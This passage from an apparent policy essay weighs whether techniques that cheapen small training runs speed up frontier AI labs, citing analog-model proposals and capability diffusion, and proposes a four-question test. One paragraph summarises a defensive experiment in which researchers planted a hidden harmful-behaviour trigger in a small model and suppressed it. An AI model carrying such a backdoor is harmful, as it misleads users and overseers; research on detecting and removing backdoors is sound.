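Anyone can apply this advice to a small model, so it avoids one weakness of the largest-scale test. If a new optimizer makes a small model more accurate after the same amount of training, the measurement shows the gain, whether or not it lasts at frontier scale.

But the advice would miss some of the techniques most useful for experiments. Software that trains the same model in half the time leaves its accuracy unchanged, so the measured side effect is zero. Training small models at a very low learning rate makes them better at ranking training data, but it would seem to reduce capabilities because the models learn so little. Researchers could fix this by also reporting the chip-hours needed to reach a given accuracy and to choose correctly between two options.

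### Objections to counting indirect benefits

A test that counted every saving on experiments would treat almost all efficiency research as harmful, along with much other work. Cheaper chips, better debugging tools and clearer statistics all help a lab run experiments. A paper warning that small runs are unreliable helps too, since labs can use it to avoid mistakes. Even Scher and colleagues, who want a ban, say that research restrictions should be as narrow as possible, and they exempt work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery.

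This is a good objection to a test based only on whether an indirect benefit exists, but it is weaker against one based on the size of the benefit. A twofold saving on runs that use 1% of a lab's experiment compute speeds up research by about 0.2%, or less than a day a year, and a regulator could reasonably ignore it. But a hundred savings this small may add up to an important speedup.

Cheaper small runs also help safety researchers. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose in *Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* that each frontier lab release a small, open copy of its largest model, with 0.5% to 5% as many parameters. Outside researchers could then use the copy to develop safety methods for the original. The proposal depends on these methods carrying over to larger models, and the paper cites some evidence that they do. In one experiment, researchers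 planted a hidden trigger for harmful behavior in a model with half a billion parameters and found a way to suppress it. When they transferred the method to models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the trigger went from working nearly every time to working less than 5% of the time.

Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog model with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, including $70,053 to train it from scratch. A technique that halved the training cost would reduce the total by 38%. However, many techniques that work only at small scale stop helping well below 8 billion parameters, and an analog trained with a different optimizer might resemble the original less. Safety researchers who work with existing small models would save even less. The trigger experiment and a similar one each used less than $80 of chip time, so the researchers had little to gain from cheaper training.

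If safety findings carry over from small models to large ones, findings about data and architecture may too, so evidence for one benefit partly supports the other. Upadhyay and colleagues regard faster innovation as a further advantage of their proposal. A reader who thinks AI is already advancing too quickly would consider it a drawback.

Hendrycks and Mazeika consider a related argument, that safety researchers need to advance capabilities to study some long-term problems. They reply that plenty of important safety work doesn't require this, and that other researchers will improve capabilities anyway. By that reasoning, a safety researcher could wait for someone else to make small runs cheaper. But the same reasoning also weakens the case against doing the work, because if others would soon have found a technique, finding it first speeds up frontier labs only briefly.

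Cheaper training also helps labs with little money. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. Under the access effect, more people can afford a given level of performance. For instance, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Under the performance effect, the same budget buys better performance. The companies that spend the most on compute also benefit from the performance effect, so they can stay ahead even as older capabilities spread.

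A technique that works only at small scale changes this pattern, because it doesn't directly improve the largest models. A lab that trains only models with fewer than a billion parameters can use the technique on all its runs. If it halves their cost, the lab's research speeds up by about 35%, and its final model also costs half as much to train. A frontier lab gains only the 1% to 7% mentioned above, so the technique helps it but narrows its lead over the smaller lab.

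A narrower lead reduces the concentration of power in a few companies, but Pilz and colleagues warn that misuse and accidents become harder to prevent when more people can train dangerous models. They expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in the largest models, with some exceptions. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 operations to train, and similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. A technique that made such models cheaper would pass a largest-scale test even though it posed a direct risk.

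### A test with four questions

None of these rules would measure how much a particular technique helps a lab with its experiments. The following test is a new proposal that combines the reasoning of the earlier sections, and nobody has tried it.

1. **What share of the lab's experiments does the technique affect?** The relevant share is of experiment compute, not of the number of runs. If it is 5%, even free small runs would speed up research by only about 2%, and an evaluator could often stop there. At 60%, free small runs would speed it up by almost half.
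2. **How large is the saving?** Researchers should measure it at the model sizes labs use and count any extra runs needed to check the results. They should also report the time saved, since shorter waits can help a lab even when small runs take little of its compute.
3. **Do the results still carry over?** They do if the technique leaves learning unchanged. Otherwise, researchers should rank the same options with and without the technique and compare the two orders. For a technique that halves the cost of every run, the rank correlation would have to be about 0.91 or higher for the extra tests to be worth it.
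4. **Does the lab already have the technique, or one as good?** Only the improvement over the lab's current method counts. If its small runs are already 1.3 times as fast as the public standard, a published technique that makes them 1.4 times as fast improves them by less than 8%.

The first two answers go into the formula for the value of cheaper runs. The third shows whether that value is real, and the fourth removes any part of it the lab already has.

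For example, suppose new software trains models of up to 1 billion parameters 1.4 times as fast without changing what they learn. At a lab like Ai2 in its earlier projects, where such models took 32% of development compute, the software would speed up research by about 4%. At a frontier lab where they took 5%, it would speed up research by 0.6%, or roughly two days a year. If the frontier lab already had software that was 1.3 times as fast, the gain would shrink to about half a day a year.

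A faster optimizer would need closer scrutiny. In the earlier four-recipe experiment, the recipe rankings under AdamW and Muon had a rank correlation of 0.8. If that were typical, a lab that planned to use AdamW in its final run would get no indirect benefit from Muon, because the compute saved would not make up for choosing worse recipes.

The people who develop a technique can answer the questions about savings and carry-over, at least for models they can afford to train. Only the labs know how they divide their compute and which methods they already have. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes that labs record the total compute they use for experiments. If they also recorded the size of each run, a regulator could work out the share of compute a technique affects without learning what the experiments were about. Labs would be more reluctant to reveal their methods, so a regulator might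 have to assume that a lab has nothing as good as the new technique, which gives an upper limit on the benefit.

Regulators and funders would still have to decide how much acceleration is too much. They would also need to check separately whether a technique directly benefits frontier models or specialized ones like AlphaFold, because a technique that does little for a lab's experiments can still make a dangerous model cheaper to train.
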